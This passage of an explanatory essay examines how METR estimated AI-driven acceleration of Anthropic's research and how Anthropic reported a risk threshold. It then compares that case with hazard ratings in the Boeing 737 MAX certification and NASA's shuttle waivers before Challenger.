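The closest substitute is a randomised trial on small tasks, in which programmers may use AI for some but not others. METR had run such a trial with experienced open-source developers. According to a discussion published by AI Engineer, access to AI slowed them down, although people had expected it to speed them up. That result is one reason METR distrusts surveys in which staff judge their own speed.

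Trials like this have become harder to run. In a February 2026 update, METR (2026) reported that 30% to 50% of developers were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Those are probably the tasks where AI helps most, so leaving them out makes the measured speed-up too low.

Counting output does not require volunteers. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used this figure in several standard economic models and concluded that coding tools alone had more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic produces. Some of his colleagues disagreed with this conclusion. He assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before and that the code was no more verbose, which seems generous because AI makes it easy to produce long code.

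Staff surveys are quick, but they measure how much AI speeds up employees' work, not how much it speeds up AI progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's employees used emoji reactions in informal polls to estimate how much the best internal model sped up their own work. The average in October was about 12 times. Even if that were accurate, the company's models would not improve 12 times faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the time needed for a research result goes on people's work and half on waiting for training runs. If AI makes the people 12 times faster, the total time falls to 1/24 + 1/2, or about 54%, so research goes about 1.85 times as fast, and it could at most double however fast the staff became.

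The extra work may also be worth less. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more of them. They presumably skipped the least promising ideas first.

Redwood Research had made a related complaint about an earlier survey. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, it asked Anthropic to define exactly what its productivity figures measured and to give the views of named leaders, and suggested that a third party conduct the interviews. METR has tried to improve the questions. A larger survey it described in May (METR, 2026) asked people how much AI increased the value of their work. Value is closer to what matters than speed, but it is still self-reported.

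The remaining method compares the company with its own past. An analyst plots how capable each new model was, measures how quickly the line rises before and after some date, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. If a capability index rose by 10 points a year before that date and by 19 afterward, progress became 1.9 times as fast. It is hard to show that AI caused the change, because the company may also have hired more people, bought more computers or been lucky.

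### METR's estimate in November

METR used this last method, along with interviews and internal records. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people that worked from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews.

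The index was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos with an unchanged trend around it. The newer internal models made a lasting acceleration more plausible and raised the estimate from about 1.7 times, in an earlier system card, to about 1.9.

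The 1.9 is one of several figures for roughly the same period, and they differ mostly because they measure different things:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 12 times | Staff members' own guesses, in informal polls, at how much faster they work |
| 8 times | Code merged per day, compared with 2021 to 2024 |
| More than 2 times | Kwa's estimate of a researcher's output, from the code figure |
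| 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Growth of Anthropic's capability index since October 2025, compared with the earlier trend |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | The same growth under other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks |
| 1.4 times | The same comparison when METR included models from all developers |
| About 2 times | METR's overall judgment for well-specified tasks |

The 95% interval looks more precise than it is, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and METR found that most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. The 1.4 is harder to dismiss. METR offered two explanations for it. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have understated their capabilities, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the old scores were too low, part of the acceleration is not real. In the invented example above,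 the ratio would fall from 1.9 to 1.4 if the index had really been rising by 13.6 points a year instead of 10.

Most of the team settled on about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The Associated Press (AP, 2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, but omitted the restriction to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that someone can grade. METR's evidence is weaker for open-ended work, such as deciding which experiment to try next.

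METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It thought that other causes, such as hiring, had played a large part in late 2025, and one employee said hiring was probably the biggest. By October 2026 it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though this was a subjective guess. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) emphasised that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

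The 80% figure matters because the threshold is ambiguous. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, other causes would have raised the pace to 1.2 times the old one without any new help from AI. AI has then multiplied the pace by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. This estimate is slightly too low because Anthropic's staff already used AI before October 2025. If AI was adding 10% to their pace then, the multiple is about 1.8. On METR's central numbers, Anthropic had roughly doubled its historical pace but had probably not quite doubled the pace it would have had without AI. The uncertainty in these estimates is much larger than the difference between the two multiples.

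Ajeya Cotra works at METR but described the assessment as her colleagues' work. After reading it together with Anthropic's policy, she concluded that "it looks like" the company had already crossed the threshold. Her conclusion seems right on the historical reading, but it seems unproven on the other reading.

### Was August an under-rating?

METR also published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold, and judged that the August report understated the acceleration.

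Anthropic sounded more certain in the public version of its report than in the private one that it had not reached a factor of two. In the public version, it wrote "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

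There is a fair case for the company's judgement. Anthropic had some reason to expect that the true figure was below the threshold, because it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. The index also depended on few recent models, whereas METR could draw on several later ones. Other informed people had expected much less acceleration. Mowshowitz records that METR's team did not anticipate substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. As late as September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimate of at least 1.5 times.

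These points support the "low" risk rating better than they support the sentence about the threshold. The rating was fair, and METR agreed with it, with access to much the same private evidence. But a company has not ruled out crossing a threshold if its best estimate is just below it and it admits in private that it may be above it. In 2025 Anthropic treated that kind of doubt as enough reason to give Claude Opus 4 stronger protections.

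The C / (C + L) rule also favours the higher rating, because the measures that follow from crossing this threshold cost little. If a fuller report and tighter security would cost $20 million, and leaving them out would cause an expected loss of $200 million, Anthropic should act once it sees about a 9% chance that it has crossed the threshold. Its private wording implies a chance well above that. The August rating therefore looks slightly too low on this threshold. It mainly harmed readers, who could not tell how close the decision had been.

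METR dates the acceleration from October 2025, four months before Anthropic reported steady progress in February. A change in the rate of progress is very hard to detect after four months, when a company has released only a model or two, and Anthropic did say its confidence was low. Measurement will therefore always detect a doubling late. By the time the trend is clear, the company has been working at the new pace for most of a year. A precautionary rating could avoid this delay, because the company would treat the threshold as crossed once it expected a doubling.

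### What METR could see, and what it could publish

METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since October 2025, when it published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, again with an unredacted copy. The access and conditions varied in later reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), from October 2026, was relatively light.

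| Review | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over the text | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026, automated research | The February report, an unpublished supplement and answers to questions | Redaction and a general veto | Nothing |
| October 2026, misalignment | The internal version of the August report | Redaction and a general veto | Nothing |
| November 2026, automated research | The private August report, benchmark scores of unreleased models, training data and staff interviews | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

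In November, METR got more access than it expected, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked to use the unreleased models nor used them. It relied on records and on people who could explain them. One record gave the date each model became available to most employees, which let METR place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

METR got better access, but Anthropic also redacted more. Anthropic told METR that the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its own findings depended on the removed material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It did not endorse Anthropic's reasoning, and noted that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would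 be ideal". Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. Mowshowitz regretted that the cuts included the analysis of what might slow progress down, since forecasts for the next year depend heavily on it.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster.

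His defence has some force, because if the danger is that AI research moves too fast, publishing ways to speed it up could add to the danger. But the same information is also a valuable trade secret for Anthropic, and an outsider can't tell which motive led to a particular redaction. Redactions mattered less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the use of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. Evidence about rogue agents probably reveals fewer trade secrets than evidence about the pace of research.

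METR took no payment from Anthropic. This removes one source of bias, since experiments have found that auditors report more accurately when the company under audit does not choose and pay them. But Anthropic seems to have chosen METR as the reviewer, and it supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR also relies on access and tokens from several AI companies for its wider research, so it has some reason to be lenient in order to keep their cooperation. The November findings suggest that METR resisted this pressure, because they contradicted Anthropic on the most important point.

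Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could reduce this dependence by requesting an external review of a Risk Report, which it can do without waiting for management to arrange one. According to Mowshowitz, the Trust had not requested a review of the August report, and he would have. The case for a review was strong because the report disclosed an eleven-month gap in the company's biological filters. However, a request from the Trust would not guarantee that the public saw more of the evidence. The Trust's independence is also limited, since *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concluded from the company's share-offering documents that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

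### How the share offering affects the incentives

On 26 October 2026, three days before METR's team finished its work at the company, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company submits in the United States before selling shares to the public. The offering could bias Anthropic's account of its own progress in either direction. The company might play down a danger that could bring regulation or frighten investors, but it also had a reason to exaggerate. Mowshowitz reads the filing as making "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, the core of the business plan, and as warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. An investor who accepts that would welcome news that AI is speeding up research. Critics had already made a similar charge. In June, days after Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public, Bloomberg's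 *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that they accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous.

Investors can sue over a material falsehood or omission in a registration document, whether it makes the company look safer or more capable than it is. This gives Anthropic a stronger reason to be accurate there than in a blog post, and makes pure invention unlikely. But the law protects people who buy shares, and they may not care about the same errors as the public. It is also harder to prove that a company misstated its expectations than that it misreported a measurement, and a plan for AI to build better AI consists largely of expectations.

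## The Boeing 737 MAX: a flight-control failure rated major

Aircraft makers have a numerical limit for acceptable risk, which AI developers' frameworks mostly lack. Engineers rate each way a system could fail by its worst credible effect, and this rating, called a hazard classification, limits how often the failure may happen. Boeing used this method on the 737 MAX but underrated a fault that contributed to two crashes within five months, which killed 346 people. Although the scale was precise, the rating depended on an assumption about how quickly pilots would react.

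### How aviation rates a failure

A manufacturer that wants to sell an airliner in the United States must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator, that the aircraft's systems are safe. Its engineers list the ways each function could fail and judge what each failure would do to the aircraft and the people aboard. Above "minor", there are three grades:

| Grade | Worst credible effect | Highest acceptable rate, per flight hour | Usual protection |
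|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Less control, less backup equipment or more work for the crew | About 1 in 100,000 | A single part may be enough; software checked to level C |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, or serious injury or death for a few people | About 1 in 10 million | Usually a backup, because few single parts are so reliable; software checked to level B |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with most of the people aboard | About 1 in 1 billion | No single failure may cause it; software checked to level A, the strictest |

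If 5,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the fleet would fly 450 million hours. Over that time, the limits would allow about 4,500 occurrences of a major failure, 45 of a hazardous one and less than one of a catastrophic one. Thousands of major failures are tolerable only if crews can cope with practically all of them.

Regulators also examine failures with higher severity ratings more closely. A manufacturer that rates a failure as major rather than something more severe can spend less on backup equipment and software checks, and can expect fewer questions.

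### What the software did

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737. During design, Boeing found that these engines tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

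The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down needlessly. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the false reading persisted, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after they released the switches. To stop it permanently, they had to flip two cutout switches, which also disabled their own electric control of the stabilizer, so they had to move it by turning a wheel by hand.

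Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the KC-46, a military refuelling aircraft. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and pilots could override it by pulling back on the controls. These details come from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's report on an 18-month investigation by its Democratic staff.

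### How the failure came to be rated major

Boeing considered the possibility that MCAS would activate when it should not, and rated this failure major in the normal range of flight and hazardous in the more extreme conditions outside it. The clearest account of Boeing's reasoning is in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates air accidents.

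Boeing reasoned that pilots would easily notice unwanted stabilizer movement, because a wheel beside them would turn, the controls would grow heavy and the aircraft would change course. They could then level the aircraft with the control column or the trim switches. If the movement continued, they would recognise a "runaway stabilizer", a fault pilots already train for, and use the cutout switches. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond to such a fault within about four seconds.

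Boeing's engineers checked this in a flight simulator by moving the stabilizer as a faulty MCAS would, and pilots judged how serious the effect was. The design at the time allowed at most 0.6 degrees of movement. But the engineers did not simulate the false angle-of-attack reading that would cause the fault. Such a reading also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the controls to warn of a stall, and brings up alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The test pilots therefore had one symptom to diagnose, whereas an airline crew would have several at once, some pointing to other problems.

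The two ratings also help to explain how a single sensor could pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sensor gives a falsely high reading once in 100,000 flight hours, which just meets the limit for a major failure. If the aircraft spends only a thousandth of its time in the extreme conditions, the sensor will fail in them about once in 100 million flight hours, which also meets the limit for a hazardous failure. But if the failure can be catastrophic in normal flight, the sensor fails 10,000 times more often than the limit for a catastrophic failure allows.

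### A stronger system with the same rating

In March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the aircraft, test pilots found that it handled poorly near a stall at low speed. Boeing responded by letting MCAS work at lower speeds and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original limit.

Accounts differ slightly on whether Boeing reassessed the rating. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing failed to re-evaluate the system after the change. The NTSB recorded in a footnote that pilots repeated the hazard assessment in a simulator and concluded that the rating should stay the same. Both accounts can be largely right, because Boeing appears to have rechecked how a stronger push felt to a pilot but later acknowledged to the FAA that it had not redone its analyses of the single and multiple failures that could cause such a push. An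 international panel of regulators, cited by the House committee, also found that Boeing had not updated some certification documents to describe the low-speed function.

The recheck could not have fixed the main weakness, because it used the same assumption about pilots. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had also discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, according to the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), a report by independent experts on Boeing's later redesign. That judgment follows if the pilot fully corrects each push before the next, but if the pilot corrects only part of each push, the errors add up, much faster with a limit of 2.5 degrees than with 0.6.

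Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the change that made MCAS stronger. He told the committee's staff that he had not known at the time that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. These facts made the extra strength dangerous. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom reported to him.

### The test pilot who took more than ten seconds

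Boeing had evidence against its assumption as early as November 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator. He found the result "catastrophic" because by then he could not stop the aircraft from going too fast. The date suggests that the simulator used the weaker, 0.6-degree version of MCAS.

From 2015 to 2018, Boeing included this result in six versions of an internal document on MCAS requirements. Boeing gave a typical reaction time there of about four seconds and noted that a reaction time of more than ten seconds made the failure catastrophic. The version dated 30 March 2016, the day managers approved the stronger MCAS, contained both the new 2.5-degree limit and the catastrophic result.

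A hazard classification is supposed to reflect the worst credible effect, and a professional test pilot's slow response is surely credible, even if, as Boeing could argue, it does not describe the average pilot. At the least, the result meant that the classification depended on a difference of a few seconds in response time, and that Boeing needed to test more pilots under realistic conditions. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared the result with the FAA, airlines or pilots. Boeing, which was not required to give the FAA these documents, confirmed that it had no record of doing so.

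Boeing's engineers raised other concerns before certification. In December 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after MCAS had worked against a pilot's corrections in a test flight, the same engineer asked what would happen if the sensor's reading was wrong. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which was false. Another wrote that he didn't think it was a safety issue, "other than the pilot could fight the MCAS input" and end up badly out of trim. A meeting that month concluded that Boeing did not need to redesign the system for a faulty sensor. NASA managers had similarly come to accept known hazards on the space shuttle.

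### What Boeing stood to lose

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without training in a simulator, which would have taken time and cost airlines money. Teal called avoiding this training a "design objective". Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had ordered 200 and had options on another 191, so the promise could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

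The discount depended on the training requirement, which was connected to the hazard rating because such ratings help determine what equipment, procedures and training an aircraft needs. A rating that assumed pilots might respond slowly would have raised the question of whether they needed practice. The cost of extra hardware does not explain the design very well, because the aircraft already carried a second sensor.

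The clearest evidence of this incentive comes from the notes of a June 2013 meeting, where Boeing employees wrote that if they emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name MCAS internally and describe the software to outsiders as an addition to an older system called speed trim. This description was technically accurate, but it made MCAS seem more familiar than it was. The FAA wrote 88 issue papers on features of the MAX that needed special attention, and none was specifically about MCAS.

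On 30 March 2016, a few hours after managers approved the stronger MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot did. That August the FAA provisionally accepted computer-based training without a simulator and estimated that it would take about two hours. When colleagues later asked about the prospect of simulator training, the chief technical pilot wrote that "Boeing will not allow that to happen".

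The C / (C + L) rule shows roughly how strong Boeing's case for the lower rating needed to be. Suppose that a higher rating would have cost the company $400 million, including the discount, and that a catastrophic fault rated too low would cost it $20 billion. The lower rating then made financial sense only if the chance that it was too low was under about 2%. After a catastrophic result in its own simulator, Boeing could hardly have put the chance that low. Even a purely self-interested company should have chosen the higher rating, which suggests that Boeing's managers either did not know about the evidence or gave more weight to a cost they could see in a contract.

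### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The FAA does not have enough staff to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

The FAA at first kept the authority to approve the two safety analyses most relevant to MCAS. It delegated one to Boeing in December 2016 and the other in January 2017, then certified the aircraft in March 2017. Boeing's own employees therefore gave final approval to the analysis that depended on the rating Boeing had proposed.

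Boeing still pays these employees, much as companies pay the credit-rating agencies that rate their securities. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that at least four of them knew about a test pilot's slow reaction and that none told the FAA. Another agreed to the 2013 plan for describing MCAS. The engineer who asked about the single sensor was also an authorised employee, and he raised his concerns with colleagues but not with the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

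Delegation has advantages because Boeing's engineers know the aircraft far better than an outside inspector could, and in this case they did find the weak points. Delegation failed because nothing required them to report what they had found, and their careers depended on a company that wanted to hear that the design was finished.

The FAA had some information about the expanded version of MCAS. Boeing told the committee that it had informed regulators many times that MCAS would work at low speeds, and that FAA staff had seen the expanded version in flight tests. But the information went to separate groups within the agency. The international panel thought that if the FAA's technical staff had known all the details, they would probably have required an issue paper, which would have brought a closer review.

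The MAX was also supposed to alert pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but a software error disabled the alert on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, and an authorised employee agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. Boeing did not tell airlines or the FAA until after the first crash, and the manual it gave Lion Air in 2018 described the alert as though it worked. Anthropic's biological filter was likewise missing when it was supposed to be in place, although Anthropic did not know this for most of the eleven months.

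### The defence that Boeing followed the guidance

Boeing's best defence is that it used assumptions the FAA had told manufacturers they could make. Boeing applied them to the flight controls of all its models, and the NTSB agreed that they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. After the first crash, the FAA reviewed the certification of MCAS and, in a draft report, found gaps in the information Boeing had provided but no breach of FAA regulations.

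The international panel could find no studies to support the FAA guidance's figures for how fast pilots recognise a fault and react to it. It noted that pilots in real accidents had often taken much longer. The FAA and industry had warned in a joint 2002 study that existing methods for assessing human error were not "very satisfactory".

The NTSB found that Boeing's assumptions about pilots did not adequately account for the effect of many simultaneous alerts. It also found that the FAA allowed such assumptions without clearly telling manufacturers to consider those alerts, and it worried that other aircraft might have the same weakness. It recommended that the FAA make all manufacturers of large airliners recheck their assessments and develop proper methods for testing assumptions about pilots.

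The defence is stronger for the original rating than for what followed. The FAA's guidance let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond correctly, partly on the condition that warnings were designed to minimise crew mistakes, but Boeing had not tested how its warnings would work together. General guidance about average pilots also could not justify setting aside a specific result for this system, which could give Boeing good reason to believe its rating was wrong even if it had complied with the rules.

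### Two crashes and a forecast of 15 more

Three airline crews faced the failure in flight. The first was flying a Lion Air 737 MAX to Jakarta on 28 October 2018, after a mechanic had fitted a replacement sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem, and the crew used the cutout switches and landed safely. The captain reported several of the alerts but not that the crew had used the switches.

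The next morning, a different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the pilots countered each push until the last few, which they did not fully correct. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

On 10 March 2019 a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX failed just after take-off, and its reading jumped to 74.5 degrees. By then Boeing and the FAA had told pilots to use the runaway stabilizer procedure after a false reading, though their first notices did not name MCAS. The crew used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was badly out of trim and they had trouble moving the stabilizer by hand. The flight data suggest that they turned the stabilizer's electric system back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people aboard died.

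The NTSB observed that the three crews responded differently and that none did what Boeing had assumed. The Ethiopian flight is especially hard to reconcile with a rating of major, because its crew knew about the right switches and the aircraft still crashed.

In December 2018, between the crashes, the FAA estimated in a risk analysis that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It said it did not have the data to justify grounding them.

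Some rough arithmetic makes the decision look less reckless, though still wrong. In the hypothetical fleet above, 15 crashes in 450 million hours is one per 30 million hours. If 250 aircraft flew as many hours a month during five months of repairs, they would log about 310,000 hours, with about a 1% chance of a crash, which an official could see as a small risk for a short time. But one crash per 30 million hours is more than 30 times the limit for a catastrophic failure, so the FAA's own estimate showed that the original rating was wrong. The second crash, less than five months after the first, suggests that even this estimate was far too low.

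The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after China, the European Union, Canada and others had acted. That December, the agency's head of aviation safety told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with the details of the analysis that had predicted the 15 crashes.

### What changed afterwards

Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares the two sensors' readings and switches itself off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can activate only once for each period of high readings, and it can no longer move the stabilizer farther than pilots can counter with the control column. The FAA's advisory board, whose members did not routinely work on certifying the aircraft, reported that the software now had to meet level A, the standard for catastrophic failures.

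The new reviews found another rating that was too low. When engineers simulated very rare faults in the flight computer's processor and memory, the stabilizer pushed the nose down in a way that the FAA's certification staff considered unacceptable. Boeing reclassified these faults as catastrophic. Because no single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe, the company then had to make the aircraft's two flight computers check each other. The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020 and required the simulator training that Boeing had tried to avoid.

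In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which changed who has to know about a rating and who checks it. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command, and how it can fail. The FAA must approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf. The law protects these employees' right to speak to the agency directly and penalises supervisors who interfere with their work.

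The Act also addresses Boeing's mistaken assumption about how people would behave. If a feature's failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, the FAA must check such assumptions itself before delegating the review of the feature's safety assessment. Boeing had rated MCAS hazardous in extreme conditions, so this rule would probably have covered it. The rule might still not apply to a feature that a manufacturer wrongly rated as major under all conditions, since the FAA would first have to notice the error.

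In August 2024 the FAA revised its main rule on system safety. The old rule distinguished only two classes of failure, while the three grades appeared in guidance and in European rules. The new rule includes all three and explicitly requires that no single fault can cause a catastrophic failure.

Manufacturers still make the first rating, and Boeing's employees still do certification work for the FAA, which renewed the company's authorisation for three years in 2025. In February 2024, an expert panel set up under the Act reported that Boeing had reorganised this work, which gave managers fewer chances to retaliate against those employees. But the panel found that retaliation was still possible, particularly through decisions about pay and layoffs.

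## NASA: known hazards waived or downgraded

Boeing rated the MCAS fault too low, but a correct rating would have helped only if people had acted on it. NASA lost two space shuttles, each with seven people aboard, to hazards it had already identified. Before the loss of Challenger in 1986, NASA had given its most severe rating to the part that failed, then waived the rule that came with the rating. Before the loss of Columbia in 2003, it had downgraded the hazard because earlier flights had survived it. NASA did not classify a dangerous 2024 test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule as a mishap until 2026.

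### What the shuttle's ratings meant

NASA kept a Critical Items List of shuttle parts whose failure could kill the crew or destroy the vehicle. NASA labeled a part "Criticality 1" if it had no backup, so that one failure could be enough, and "Criticality 1R" (R for redundancy) if it had a backup. Both labels described how bad a failure would be, but not how likely it was.

The shuttle programme's rules required most systems to be at least "fail-safe", meaning they could suffer one failure and still end the mission successfully. A system without a backup broke this rule, so NASA had to redesign it or grant a waiver, a formal exemption with written reasons.

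### Challenger: the right rating and a waiver

The shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were stacks of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup, sealed each joint between segments (a "field joint") against hot gas. In 1977 a pressure test showed that the metal parts of the joint bent apart under load, which could leave the second ring with nothing to press against. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, asked for changes and warned of "catastrophic failure". The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, did not think the bending would cause significant problems.

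According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, NASA rated the joint 1R in November 1980, although it noted in the entry that nobody knew whether the second ring would seal once the pressure passed about 40% of its expected maximum. After more tests, Marshall's managers concluded that they could not count on the backup, and on 17 December 1982 they changed the rating to 1. They listed the effect of a leak as the loss of the mission, vehicle and crew, so NASA had the correct severity on file for three years before the accident.

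On 28 March 1983 Michael Weeks, a senior official at NASA headquarters, signed a waiver, and the next shuttle flew a week later. Two shuttle managers told the commission's investigators that NASA had approved the waiver so that the flight could go ahead. Weeks denied that the waiver and the flight were connected. He said people in the programme had considered the boosters "one of the least worrisome things we had".

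The written case for the waiver cited successful tests and the good record of the Titan, an older rocket with only one O-ring in each joint. It also included a Thiokol engineer's argument that the second ring would stay in place, which contradicted the new rating. Several managers still believed that the joint had a working backup unless its parts fit together unusually badly. Glynn Lunney, who had helped approve the waiver, admitted to the commission that he knew of no experience showing this.

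Some documents at Marshall and Thiokol still listed the joint as 1R long after the change. In February 1985, NASA's top-level pre-launch review accepted seal damage partly because of "redundancy", which the agency had officially stopped relying on two years earlier.

### The damage grew and so did the limit

The designers had expected no hot gas to reach the O-rings. But the commission's record of flights shows heat or gas damage to at least one booster seal on two of the first nine flights and 12 of the next 15.

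| Flight | What inspectors found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a first ring | Nobody raised it at the top-level review for the next flight |
| February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | NASA accepted that some erosion would occur |
| January 1985 | Gas had got past first rings in both boosters, and heat had reached a second ring for the first time | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable" but "acceptable" |
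| April 1985 | In a nozzle joint, a first ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches; the second had lost 0.032 | Marshall imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for every later flight |
| October 1985 | Gas had got past first rings in two field joints | Nobody raised it at the top-level review for the next flight |

NASA accepted O-ring erosion in 1984 because Thiokol had calculated that a ring could lose at most 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a laboratory test. The margin was about 5%. A year later a nozzle ring lost nearly twice the calculated maximum, because the calculation had assumed that the first ring would seal. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested that this should also have cast doubt on the analysis for the field joints.

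One of NASA's safety checks made the damage more common. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the rings to look for leaks, and the air blew holes in the putty that protected the rings from hot gas. As they raised the pressure used on the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. NASA and Thiokol knew this but kept the higher pressure, because at a lower pressure the putty could hide a ring that did not seal.

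Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed the launch constraint in July 1985. A constraint was supposed to hold until engineers had fixed the problem or had good reason to believe it would not recur on the next flight. NASA's rules required Marshall to tell the next level of management about the constraint, but those managers apparently never knew. In December Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problems, although the repair was unfinished. The Thiokol manager who drafted the request was asked why by the commission and answered, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986 a Marshall record listed the problem as closed. Mulloy called this entry a mistake, but because of it the constraint did not come up as an open item in Challenger's launch review.

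Challenger launched five days later, with the joints at about 31°F. In tests the previous year, Thiokol had squeezed O-rings between metal plates and then moved the plates apart, as happens in the joint. At 100°F the ring kept contact, and at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, Thiokol's engineers warned about the cold the night before the launch, but company executives and Marshall's managers rejected a delay.

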